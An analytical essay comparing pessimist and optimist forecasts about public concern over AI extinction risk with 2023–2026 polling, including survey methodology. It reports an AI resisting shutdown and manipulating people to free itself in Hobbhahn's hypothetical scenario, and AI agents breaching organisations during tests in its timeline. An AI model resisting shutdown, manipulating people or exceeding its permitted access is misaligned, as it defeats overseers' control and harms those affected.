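# Forecasts of public indifference to AI catastrophe, and what polls from 2023 to 2026 found

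## What was predicted about public opinion, and what polls can measure

Since 2023, pollsters, mostly in the United States, have repeatedly asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) will take jobs, whether governments should regulate it, and whether it could wipe out humanity. Large majorities say they are worried. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Yet almost nobody mentions AI when asked to name the country's main problem in their own words. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a table of monthly survey results, 1% of Americans gave an answer in September 2026 that the firm classified as "advancement of computers/technology".

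Some people who feared an AI catastrophe expected the public to dismiss the danger or forget it quickly. Some who were hopeful about AI expected the fear to fade as people used the technology, or expected society to handle the risk calmly. The 73% seems inconsistent with the pessimists' forecasts, while the 1% seems to support them, so the forecasts can't be tested without knowing what each figure measures.

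Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans, or leaves survivors permanently unable to decide their own future. Writers on the subject describe two main routes. People might use AI as a weapon, for instance to design a virus that spreads too fast for vaccines to contain. Or AI systems more capable than their makers might pursue aims that nobody intended and resist correction until people can no longer regain control. Researchers disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are. Pollsters tend not to specify a route, so respondents imagine their own. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing the harm.

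### Belief, concern, salience and effect

Forecasts and headlines about "what the public thinks" of the risk of AI catastrophe conflate four things: whether people believe the risk is real, whether they are concerned about it, whether they rank it above other issues, and whether their opinions change votes or laws. Political scientists call the third salience, meaning how prominent an issue is in people's minds when they name the country's problems or choose a candidate.

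People can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely. *The Argument*, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of them thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. This share is far below Quinnipiac's 73%, but the two results do not conflict. Someone who puts the chance at one in twenty would not call extinction likely but might still be very concerned about it.

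Much of the public's concern about AI has nothing to do with extinction. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026), a round-up of polls, cites an Economist/YouGov survey in which 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. It also cites a Politico poll in which 29% picked higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% the risk of blackouts and 21% job losses.

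The poll in *The Argument* also found that voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction were hardly more likely than others to rank it among their top two issues. Only 6% of all voters ranked AI that high. Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, nearly all left AI out of their top two (25% of all voters), leaving about 2% who both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. AI was therefore a top-two issue for roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely and about 5% of everybody else. Because the figures are rounded to whole points, that gap is too small to be meaningful.

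Of the four items, effect is the only one that survey questions cannot settle. Political scientists use the term policy responsiveness for how closely laws and official decisions follow majority opinion. To judge it, they have to look at statutes and election results as well as polls.

A forecast that the public will not take AI catastrophe seriously could mean that people will laugh at the idea of extinction, or that the idea will not change how they vote. Suppose a pollster calls Denise, an invented 54-year-old school bus driver in Ohio. She has seen interviews with worried scientists, and she says that AI could well cause human extinction and that she is very concerned. Asked to name the biggest problem facing the country, she says prices, because she bought groceries that morning. In November she votes for the candidate she trusts on health insurance, without knowing what either candidate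 thinks about AI, and she never writes to her representative about it. She is not being careless or contradicting herself. Denise fits the second forecast but not the first.

Public opinion about AI can affect election results even when few voters consider AI a top issue. In a candidate election, voters weigh AI against issues such as prices and health insurance, but on a local ballot measure they decide a single question. In November 2026, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centres, the large computer buildings on which AI runs, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Those voters could oppose a data centre without considering the issue the most important in the country.

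### Whom the pollsters ask

American polls draw on three populations. Adults are everyone 18 or older, including many people who never vote. Registered voters have signed up to vote, though many of them won't. Likely voters are the people a pollster expects to vote, usually based on questions about past voting, interest in the campaign and intention to vote. Firms use different methods to identify likely voters, so two firms can classify different people as likely voters from the same interviews.

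Whether a poll samples all adults or likely voters can change its results on AI, because opinion on AI differs by age. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 9–13 October 2026, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a radio station's copy of the ABC report. Younger adults vote less often than older ones, so a sample of likely voters would be older and probably slightly less negative about AI than a sample of all adults.

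Pollsters also differ in how they find people. For a probability panel, a firm recruits people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, and surveys them repeatedly. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, cautions that the firm knows the chance of selecting each address or phone number, but not the chance that the person selected will join the panel or keep answering. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers recruited through sources such as advertisements and reward websites. The firm then weights their responses, counting some more heavily than others so that the sample resembles the population in age, education and other traits.

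Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three probability panels with three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all, who answered the same questionnaire in the summer of 2021. Pew checked their answers against known benchmarks. Dutwin (2025) grants that opt-in estimates often come close to the benchmarks for the nation as a whole but finds them less stable for subgroups, and he points to criticism of how opt-in panels represent Hispanic respondents and adults under 30. He runs AmeriSpeak, a probability panel, so he has an interest in the outcome. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that readers can no longer infer much about a survey's accuracy from its use of a probability sample. They also have an interest, since they work for Verasight, which conducts both kinds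 of survey. If an opt-in survey about AI finds a national majority of 70%, most of the public probably does hold that view, but a claim from the same survey about young Hispanic men deserves much less trust.

The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. If a pollster picks *n* people at random and a share *p* of them gives some answer, then in about 95 samples out of 100 the true share in the population lies within

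1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

of the share in the sample. For 1,001 people who split evenly, that comes to 3.1 percentage points. Gallup gives ±4 for a sample of that size, because weighting adds noise of its own. The margin is widest at 50% and narrows towards either end of the scale. For an answer that 1% of people give, it is about 0.6 of a point before weighting, so bad luck could hardly have turned a true 5% into Gallup's 1%.

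Smaller samples have wider margins of error. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll had a margin of ±2 points for all 2,545 adults and ±2.8 for questions asked of only half of them. A change between two polls includes the sampling error of both. If each poll has a margin of ±4, the margin on the difference is about ±5.7, so a three-point rise in worry from one to the next may be due to sampling error alone.

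All of this arithmetic assumes random selection, but pollsters also publish margins of error for surveys of volunteers. Rowland (2026), in *Poll: Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns*, reports a margin of ±1.95 points for a survey of 2,527 registered voters reached through an opt-in panel and text messages. The formula gives the same margin for a random sample of that size, so the figure doesn't account for any difference in opinion between people who join opt-in panels and people who don't.

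### How the question shapes the answer

An agree/disagree item asks respondents whether they agree with a single statement, such as "AI could cause human extinction". The format is cheap and quick, but it suffers from acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Suppose that 30% of people hold a view, and that 15% of the sample, spread evenly across both camps, will agree with anything. Then 40.5% will agree with the statement, and 74.5% of a matching group will agree with its opposite. The two results add up to 115%, and the extra 15 points are the share of people who would agree with either statement. Some pollsters check for this by splitting their sample in half and giving each half one of the two statements.

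The effect is large enough to mislead specialists. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* reviews 60 articles on false beliefs. Of the 28 that asked survey respondents about a conspiratorial or false claim, 27 used a format prone to this bias. Polls could plausibly overstate belief in extinction from AI in the same way, since it is a dramatic claim that many respondents have thought little about. Much of the research on questionnaires supports asking about the claim directly ("How likely is it that...?") rather than asking respondents whether they agree with it.

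A forced choice makes the respondent pick between two competing positions, as Quinnipiac did with humans and AI agents. This prevents respondents from agreeing with everything, but the result depends on how fairly the pollster words each side and whether the question mentions a drawback. Pew Research Center's guide to writing questions gives a well-known example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Similarly, in the Politico poll that Draeger cites, 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50 a month.

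Answer scales have a similar effect on poll results but get less notice. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Four weeks later, in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. These figures count different steps on a scale, so they could differ even if nobody changed their mind.

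An open-ended question gives respondents no list of answers. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and its staff sort the replies into categories. A reply that AI will take people's jobs could be counted under unemployment or technology. With a closed list, respondents only have to recognise an issue, not recall it. Pew Research Center (2025) describes an experiment on what mattered to voters, in which people chose nearly every issue more often when it was listed than when they had to think of it themselves. Closed-list polls also differ in how many choices they count. The survey that Rowland describes let voters pick three issues out of 21, while *The Argument* counted a top two.

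Differently worded questions can produce poll results that seem to contradict each other. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in exit polls, which interview people who have just voted or voted early. Mills reports that after the same election Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the options, at 1%, when his respondents named what drove their vote. Some of the gap arises because data centres and AI are different things, but the wording also matters, since a voter can have many major factors and only one or two that drove the vote.

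Some polls on AI come from groups that campaign for regulation, and others from companies or groups that oppose it. Their numbers are not usually false, and a reputable firm often does the interviewing. But the client can influence which questions the firm asks, their order and preamble, and which results are published. Readers can check whether the full questionnaire is public and whether a pollster with no stake in the issue got a similar result from a differently worded question. When the only evidence is one advocate's agree/disagree question, its percentage is best treated as an upper limit on support for the advocate's position.

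### Events between 2022 and 2026

Poll results on AI only make sense next to what people had recently heard. Five moments matter most:

- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, the chatbot through which most people first met modern AI.
- **22 March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, publishes an open letter that asks AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months.
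- **30 May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, publishes a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it.
- **July 2026.** Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, discloses a break-in, and OpenAI concludes that its own AI agents probably carried it out during a test. At the end of the month Anthropic discloses that its models had breached three organisations in tests of their own.
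- **3 November 2026.** The United States holds its midterm elections. Democrats win control of Congress, and political groups that favour faster AI development get little for their heavy spending, as Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports.

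## The pessimists' forecast that the public would not take extinction risk seriously

The best-known pessimistic forecasts were made between 2017 and the spring of 2023, before most of the polling on AI began. The forecasters thought that advanced AI might well kill everyone, and they expected society to respond late or weakly. Their reasons varied, and public indifference was only one of them.

### Why alarm would stay embarrassing

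Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how humanity could survive AI more intelligent than people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) responded to people who thought it was too early to prepare for AGI and wanted to wait for an event that showed it was near. He argued that no event would settle whether AGI was near.

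His argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke grew thick enough to make them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, and everyone sees that the others look calm.

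A fire alarm gets people to leave a building, although it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. People leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody risks looking foolish. He concluded that people hesitate over smoke more from fear of embarrassment than from doubt about whether there is a fire.

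Yudkowsky wrote that with AGI, "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". Some people had once expected that a computer beating the world chess champion would be a sign that AGI was getting closer, but after Deep Blue did it in 1997, it was easy to say that chess had turned out to be simpler than people thought. Yudkowsky was more impressed by AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, but he expected others to explain it away in the same way.

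Inventors' own predictions had not given reliable warning either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

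He suspected that experts who called AGI distant had no worked-out forecast behind their confidence. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive feat that they were sure AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two people offered tentative answers. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two machine learning conferences. On average, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people in 121 years. A random subset, asked about every "task" instead, gave 44 years. A commenter on the essay offered a less damning explanation for part of the gap. The first group had already given dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations, so they may have chosen a later date for all occupations to stay consistent.

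Yudkowsky wrote mainly about experts. According to him, leading scientists had said they would believe AGI was imminent when they could see how to build it, when their work no longer felt difficult, or when their AI impressed them in ways that still seemed magical. He thought all of these signs would come too late. Ordinary people appear in the essay mostly as worriers whom the scientists scorn. He imagined experts, close to the end, explaining that "foolish laypeople" didn't realise how much effort it took to make current systems work.

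His one prediction about mass fear was that any general panic would come about by coincidence, from terrible reasoning, after something like a Hollywood film, and would focus on relatively trivial dangers. A poll in which most people say they are worried about AI therefore doesn't refute him. The students in the smoky room may have been worried too, and people can tell a pollster they are worried without having to act on it in front of others. To refute him, critics would need to find an event after which scientists, officials and the public all accepted that AGI was close and that it was time to act.

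This makes the forecast hard to score, since a worried public that does nothing fits it as well as an indifferent one. Some of the details are easier to check. Yudkowsky expected prestigious heads of AI research groups to keep mocking fears of total destruction until AGI was almost complete. In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies instead signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction, but it gave no date and so left open whether the danger was near.

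Yudkowsky thought even a much clearer sign would not help, because of what he called the law of continued failure. Suppose a country protects all its bank accounts with a nine-digit number in plain text, and then a hundred million of those numbers leak. He argued that a country competent enough to react well would not have built such a system, so this one should be expected to blunder again. He made an exception for institutions that do most things right and fail at only one or two steps. His argument therefore depends on how badly governments were handling AI beforehand, and people who rate governments more highly have less reason to accept it.

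Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, also put much of the blame on people with influence. Max Tegmark, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, which had published its open letter a month earlier. The title refers to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film meant as a satire on climate change. In it, scientists have a workable plan to deflect an object on course to destroy the Earth, but they can't compete with celebrity gossip for attention, and lobbyists and politicians get in the way. Tegmark thought the film fitted AI even better, because half of the AI researchers in a recent survey had given AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and the most influential responses had been "denial, mockery, and resignation".

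He went through these responses one at a time, and few of them came from ordinary people:

- Some people told him that intelligence beyond the human level was impossible.
- Others said that it was a long way off. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.
- Most media, politicians and AI researchers, he said, talked about AI's other risks and hardly mentioned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.
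- AI companies had ignored precautions that he considered conventional wisdom, such as not teaching a powerful AI to write code and not connecting it to the internet.

He thought money explained part of the denial, because most AI researchers receive funding from large technology companies, directly or indirectly. He also blamed habits of mind that everyone shares. People find it hard to anticipate exponential change or to fear something nobody has experienced.

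These explanations could apply to the public, but Tegmark offered no evidence about what most people believed. His opinion of governments did not improve as AI became a bigger topic. In September 2023, several months after the AI companies' leaders signed the sentence about extinction, he said in TIME's *Max Tegmark* that regulation had moved even more slowly than he expected and that the same film best depicted where things were heading.

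### Whether people would forget the warnings and the incidents

Yudkowsky was concerned with signs that come before a disaster, while Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, imagined how people would react to the disasters themselves. His *The next decades might be wild* (2022), published two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, describes the period up to 2050, assuming that AI had an even chance of transforming the economy by about 2036. Hobbhahn said he had low confidence in the exact events.

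In his story, hackers in the 2030s steal a drug company's AI model and publish it in the name of democracy. Someone uses the model to design a lethal virus and releases it at Dubai airport. The virus kills its hosts faster than it can spread, so only about 1,000 people die, although a slightly different one might have killed up to two billion. The public condemns the hackers, but legislators pass no major law, and people forget the incident within a week.

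Later in Hobbhahn's scenario, an AI personal assistant messages isolated people who live near its data centre, apparently to form a cult that will break in and free it. A medical AI hacks a large computing cluster and resists being switched off until its operators have to destroy the whole facility. People are concerned, but Hobbhahn wrote that the news is "as quickly forgotten as an oil spill in the 2010s", because a politician's latest post or a celebrity's new partner soon replaces it. Companies also have a reason to continue, since they keep the profits from each AI system while other people pay for most of the damage.

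Hobbhahn portrayed a public that is indifferent at first but later demands regulation. Before 2030, he wrote, legislators rarely take up the problem of AI systems that pursue unintended aims, because voters don't care about it and have more pressing complaints about AI, such as scams. The political parties also make AI safety part of their culture wars, and each attaches its own causes to any law on the subject. In the 2030s, the public demands regulation of AI companies much as it demanded regulation of banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments respond with laws that improve their ratings but achieve almost nothing else.

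Hobbhahn's scenario is therefore compatible with polls in which large majorities want regulation. Matthew Barnett, who criticised the pessimists in 2023, nevertheless cited it as an example of what he called inattentive humanity, the assumption that society will not notice AI risk or will do little about it. In April 2023 Hobbhahn added a note saying he now expected many of the events he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030, so the scenario may be tested sooner.

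Stefan Schubert, who commented on the scenario, did not believe that people would forget so easily. He wrote that oil spills upset people, but that people understand them and don't normally expect one spill to be followed by a series of others. In Hobbhahn's story, the harm comes from a new technology that people understand poorly and that gets much more powerful every year. Schubert therefore expected it to frighten people far more than an oil spill does.

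Schubert's point is good, because how much people fear an accident depends partly on what they think it implies about the future. A plane crash that investigators trace to a storm is less frightening than one that nobody can explain. But Hobbhahn was describing a different process, in which the news moves on to another subject. Both could be right. After an AI disaster, more people might tell pollsters that they are worried, and stay worried for years, while hardly anyone names AI as the country's biggest problem a month later.

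In mid-2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, worried that concern about extinction from AI would fade. Prominent scientists and company heads had warned of the risk, and political leaders had promised to examine it. But the contributor thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. In that case the public would spend the next few years seeing AI's benefits and everyday harms, but no catastrophe. By 2028 the warnings might look silly, and politicians who had staked their reputations on them would be embarrassed. The danger might become acute at about that time, and leaders who remembered what had seemed a false alarm would be harder to persuade.

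The contributor wanted people to keep giving warnings, but advised them to say openly that nobody knew when such an AI would arrive. The contributor also advised working with researchers who study present harms such as discrimination, since those researchers would probably look right in five years. One reader replied that even if the most powerful AI was decades away, AI would be doing such impressive things in 2033 that few people would think the warnings had been foolish. The contributor called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader disagreed, and expected people who benefited from AI and saw no disaster to become less willing to admit the risk existed.

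Warning too early does harm only if people take the warning seriously at first. The contributor was therefore describing a public that might believe the warnings for a while and then stop, which is a different problem from ridicule. Polls from 2023 to 2026 can show whether that had begun, but they can't show what people will think after ten or twenty years without a catastrophe.

### Pessimists who found the public more receptive

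MIRI (2024) said in a January strategy update that the general public and policymakers had been "more receptive" in 2023 to arguments about extinction from AI than it had expected, and that their responses had been fairly reasonable. Its leaders had been surprised by the reception of Yudkowsky's February 2023 interview on the podcast *Bankless* and his March article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. The article was the magazine's most visited web page for a week.

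Later that year MIRI's chief executive attended one of the United States Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings with outside experts. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened the meeting by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI said it would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of the year.

None of this measures public opinion directly. People visit a web page out of curiosity as well as agreement, and the participants in a Senate forum on AI are not typical voters. MIRI had spent most of its earlier years on research and talking to technical specialists, so it had few chances to learn how others would react. Still, its leaders had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own mistake, and they changed their plans because of it.

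They described the change as a shift in the Overton window, the range of ideas people can propose in public without seeming absurd. MIRI now put policy and communications ahead of research. Its main goal became an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood how to make it safe. If governments would not agree, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

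MIRI's other reason, besides public receptiveness, was that it had lost hope that researchers would solve the technical problem in time, partly because the AI models behind ChatGPT had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in the update. She thought that MIRI's advantage lay in longer-term research, and that persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus would achieve more than hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

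In May MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy that set out what the change meant in practice. MIRI wanted to reach policymakers and their advisers first, but also the general public, because it reasoned that elected officials want to please their constituents and that regulation becomes more likely as more people call for it. It rejected advice to be more diplomatic and said it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window. It planned a new website and a short book for general readers, left protests to other groups, and asked its supporters to vote with extinction risk in mind.

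MIRI's leaders still thought their policy work was very unlikely to succeed, though less unlikely than the alternatives. They also feared that legislators would bargain any law on the subject down to an ineffective compromise, much as governments do in Hobbhahn's version of the 2030s. But MIRI's leaders no longer expected people outside their field to ignore them.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who also feared advanced AI, expected a stronger public reaction. In 2023 he forecast a moral backlash that would slow the development of AGI. A reader who agreed with him reported that when people with no connection to the industry heard that OpenAI's mission was to build systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, they immediately called it dystopian. The reader said the only obstacle to a backlash was that most people did not yet believe such systems were coming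 soon. Miller replied that he thought this was correct.

Miller worried that if AI caused mass unemployment, the companies responsible would have every incentive to direct public anger at immigrants or outsourcing. He thought AI companies were not yet willing to run such campaigns, but he expected them to behave like any other industry facing a public backlash.

Miller and Yudkowsky seem to contradict each other, but a backlash doesn't require many people to expect extinction. People might turn against AI because they lose their jobs, dislike its makers or object to a data centre near their homes. Yudkowsky had predicted that any panic would focus on relatively trivial dangers, so a public campaign about electricity bills would fit his prediction as well as Miller's. They differed on whether such a reaction would do any good. Miller thought it would slow AGI, while Yudkowsky expected public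 fear to have no connection with how close AGI was.

### Claims that evidence can check

Pessimists used the claim that "the public will not take AI risk seriously", or something like it, to cover several different predictions, so nobody can test it as it stands. Three of those predictions are specific enough to check against polls and laws.

| Claim | Who held something close to it | What would count against it |
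|---|---|---|
| People will find the idea of extinction from AI absurd. | MIRI, to some degree, until 2023; Tegmark, mostly about influential people | Most people treat extinction as a real possibility, in polls with differently worded questions |
| People will quickly forget AI incidents. | Hobbhahn | Worry rises after an incident and is still higher months later, when pollsters repeat the same question |
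| Institutions will not act effectively. | Yudkowsky, Hobbhahn and Tegmark | Governments pass binding rules that change how companies build their most powerful systems |

The claim about absurdity is the one polls can test most directly, provided they don't rely on a single agree/disagree question. Low estimates of the risk would not be enough to confirm it, since people can take an unlikely outcome seriously.

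Testing the claim about forgetting requires a serious incident and at least two polls with the same question and similar samples, one before the incident and one well after it. The Hugging Face break-in resembles Hobbhahn's stories, but it caused nothing like the 1,000 deaths in his story of a pathogen attack. If people forgot the break-in within weeks, that would be only weak evidence that they would forget an attack that deadly.

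Counting laws is not enough to judge how institutions respond, because in Hobbhahn's scenario governments pass several that do nothing. The useful questions are what a law requires of the companies building the most capable systems, who enforces it, and whether those companies change what they do because of it.

The claim about absurdity can be false even if the other two are true. Most people could accept that AI might cause human extinction, lose interest in each incident after a few days, and elect representatives who pass only symbolic laws. Voters like Denise, the invented bus driver, could produce this outcome. Conversely, scientists could persuade governments to regulate AI strictly while most voters still regarded extinction as science fiction. The pessimists would then have been right about public opinion but wrong about its effect on policy.

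## The optimists' forecasts that fear would fade or be handled calmly

People who were hopeful about AI made two conflicting forecasts about public opinion. The first was that fear would fade as people used AI and found that the harms they expected didn't arrive. The second was that people would go on worrying, perhaps more each year, and governments would respond with sensible rules. Polls showing a rise in worry would count against the first forecast but fit the second.

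### The tech panic cycle

The fullest forecast that fear would fade came in May 2023 from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro argued that fear of a new technology rises and then declines as the public becomes familiar with it. They called this four-stage pattern the tech panic cycle.

In the first stage, Trusting Beginnings, only inventors, specialists and commentators know much about the technology, and fear stays low until critics raise the alarm. During Rising Panic, legislators repeat the fears in hearings and draft laws, industries that feel threatened join in, and journalists compete for the most dramatic story. Fear peaks at what Grady and Castro call the height of hysteria. Deflating Fears begins when the public takes up the technology and sees that many of the feared harms will never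 happen. Scandals still set off "micropanics", but these don't last. In the final stage, Moving On, people ridicule the old fears and the critics turn to a newer technology.

Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text, images or music from simple requests, in the Rising Panic stage. They traced the start of the panic to 2022, when an artist won a state fair competition with an AI-generated picture. By the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority had banned ChatGPT, members of the European Parliament were drafting special rules for generative AI, and more than 25,000 people had signed the open letter asking for a pause. ITIF's press release, *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"*, described the panic as being in its most volatile stage.

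Their evidence is the history of three earlier technologies. In the late nineteenth century, newspapers blamed cheap novels for murders and suicides, and one reported that an eleven-year-old had gone to an asylum for repeating lines from a novel. In the 1920s, after records had brought jazz into people's homes, headlines blamed it for murder and delinquency, and a physician at Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Herbert Samuel, Britain's Home Secretary, said in 1916 that films were responsible for much of a recent rise in juvenile delinquency, but in 1932 he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

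These stories show that newspapers, officials and rival industries have often exaggerated the dangers of new media, but they are much weaker evidence of what ordinary people felt. Grady and Castro rely mostly on press clippings, speeches and official orders, and the one opinion poll in their three histories did not measure fear. It found that 73% of Americans wanted legal action against the American Federation of Musicians, a union that stopped its members from making recordings in 1942. This suggests that people liked records, but it isn't evidence that they had ever feared them.

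The film example also counts somewhat against the idea that familiarity cures fear. By 1910 about 26 million Americans a week were going to nickelodeons, cinemas that charged five cents, but Grady and Castro place the peak of hysteria over film in the 1920s. For at least ten years, then, film became more popular while alarm about it grew.

In two of the three cases, fear subsided after people acted on it. Hollywood's production code required films to promote good behaviour, and British film censors went from two rules in 1913 to seven by 1926. The musicians' union gave up its recording ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro concede that some past risks were real and that "society and markets often adapted to mitigate risks". If so, fear may have declined partly because of the response to it, and these histories don't show how much it would have declined through familiarity alone.

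This matters for their advice. They told legislators to hold off on any new law aimed directly at generative AI until the final stage of the cycle, and then to address actual harms. But legislators can recognise that stage only by seeing that the fears were wrong. If a serious fear proved right, the stage would never arrive, and legislators who followed the advice would still be waiting when the harm occurred. Someone could also accept the forecast and conclude instead that governments should pass laws before the public loses interest.

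### Panic as a habit, and wonder as a routine

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a similar historical argument a month later. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has sparked a "moral panic", a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy society or the world. He granted that a panic can start from a legitimate concern, but argued that it inflates the concern so much that serious problems become harder to deal with.

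Andreessen also rejected the fear of extinction on grounds that don't depend on history. He argued that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it has no goals of its own. He also asked what observation could ever prove the people who fear extinction wrong. To explain why others were listening to them, he used economists' distinction, drawn from Prohibition in the United States, between "Baptists", who sincerely want a ban, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from it. In his view, the Bootleggers usually get what they want.

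Andreessen's essay predicts little about public opinion. He predicted that most of the feared harms would not occur, but not that people would stop fearing them. On jobs, he came close to predicting that the fear would persist. He described fear of machines taking work as a panic that has recurred for hundreds of years, most recently over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s. By late 2019, he wrote, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever, yet the mistaken idea "will not die". His account suggests that the panic about AI should pass but that another will probably follow.

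Most of what he wrote about the future was recommendation. He thought existing laws already covered crimes committed with AI, wanted governments to use AI to defend against them, and urged the West to push AI into its economy as fast as possible to stay ahead of China. His firm invests in AI companies, so he had money at stake. He was also writing mainly for a narrower audience than the public. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reports his explanation that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

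In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote of AI that "after some initial shock, most of us are pretty used to it". (The singularity is the point at which technological progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what follows.) He wrote that people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon start wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. He expected this to continue, so that the arrival of AI far more capable than people would probably feel "impressive but manageable" to those living through it.

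Altman was describing amazement, though, which can fade while fear grows. Using a chatbot every day may make an accountant less amazed by it and more worried about her job. Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and some things to go badly wrong. He was confident because he believed people can adapt to almost anything, as they did when the industrial revolution changed their work.

He recommended that companies make superintelligence cheap and widely available, within broad limits decided by society, but only after researchers had solved the alignment problem. He defined solving it as guaranteeing that AI systems work towards what people collectively want over the long term. He did not say how researchers would do this, or what should happen if they failed.

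*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a Faster, Please newsletter post that favours rapid technological progress, treated Altman's essay as an attempt to calm people down. It cited Pew research in which 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, against 56% of experts. If that reading is right, Altman was partly trying to create the calm he described, not just reporting it.

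Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and fears catastrophe, disputed Altman's description in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* and asked who "us" was meant to be. If it meant the population of the United States or the world, he thought the claim was plainly false. He said even he had not found the time to work out everything the newest models could do. He thought people were "used to" AI only in the sense that they were busy, picked up a few easy uses and ignored the rest. He thought this also explained why the world still looked so normal, since most people didn't yet know what AI could do.

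Mowshowitz had a more basic objection to the argument from past adaptation. Earlier inventions were tools that made people more capable, so there was always more for people to do. AI that is better than people at everything would not be a tool in that sense. He gave the example of chess, where computers overtook people, but for a short time a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. After that, the person added nothing. He also pointed out that nobody adapts to an event that kills them. People's calm beforehand is therefore little evidence that the event will be gentle.

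### The technologies missing from the list

Critics of the panic cycle also object that its evidence comes from technologies such as novels, records and films, whose feared harms mostly did not arrive, so the alarmists always end up looking foolish. Grady and Castro anticipated part of this reply, writing that people who predict disaster often claim that "this time is different". They also pointed out that one critic, the former technologist Tristan Harris, was wrong to say that nobody had been upset about bicycles, since newspapers had accused bicycles of driving people insane.

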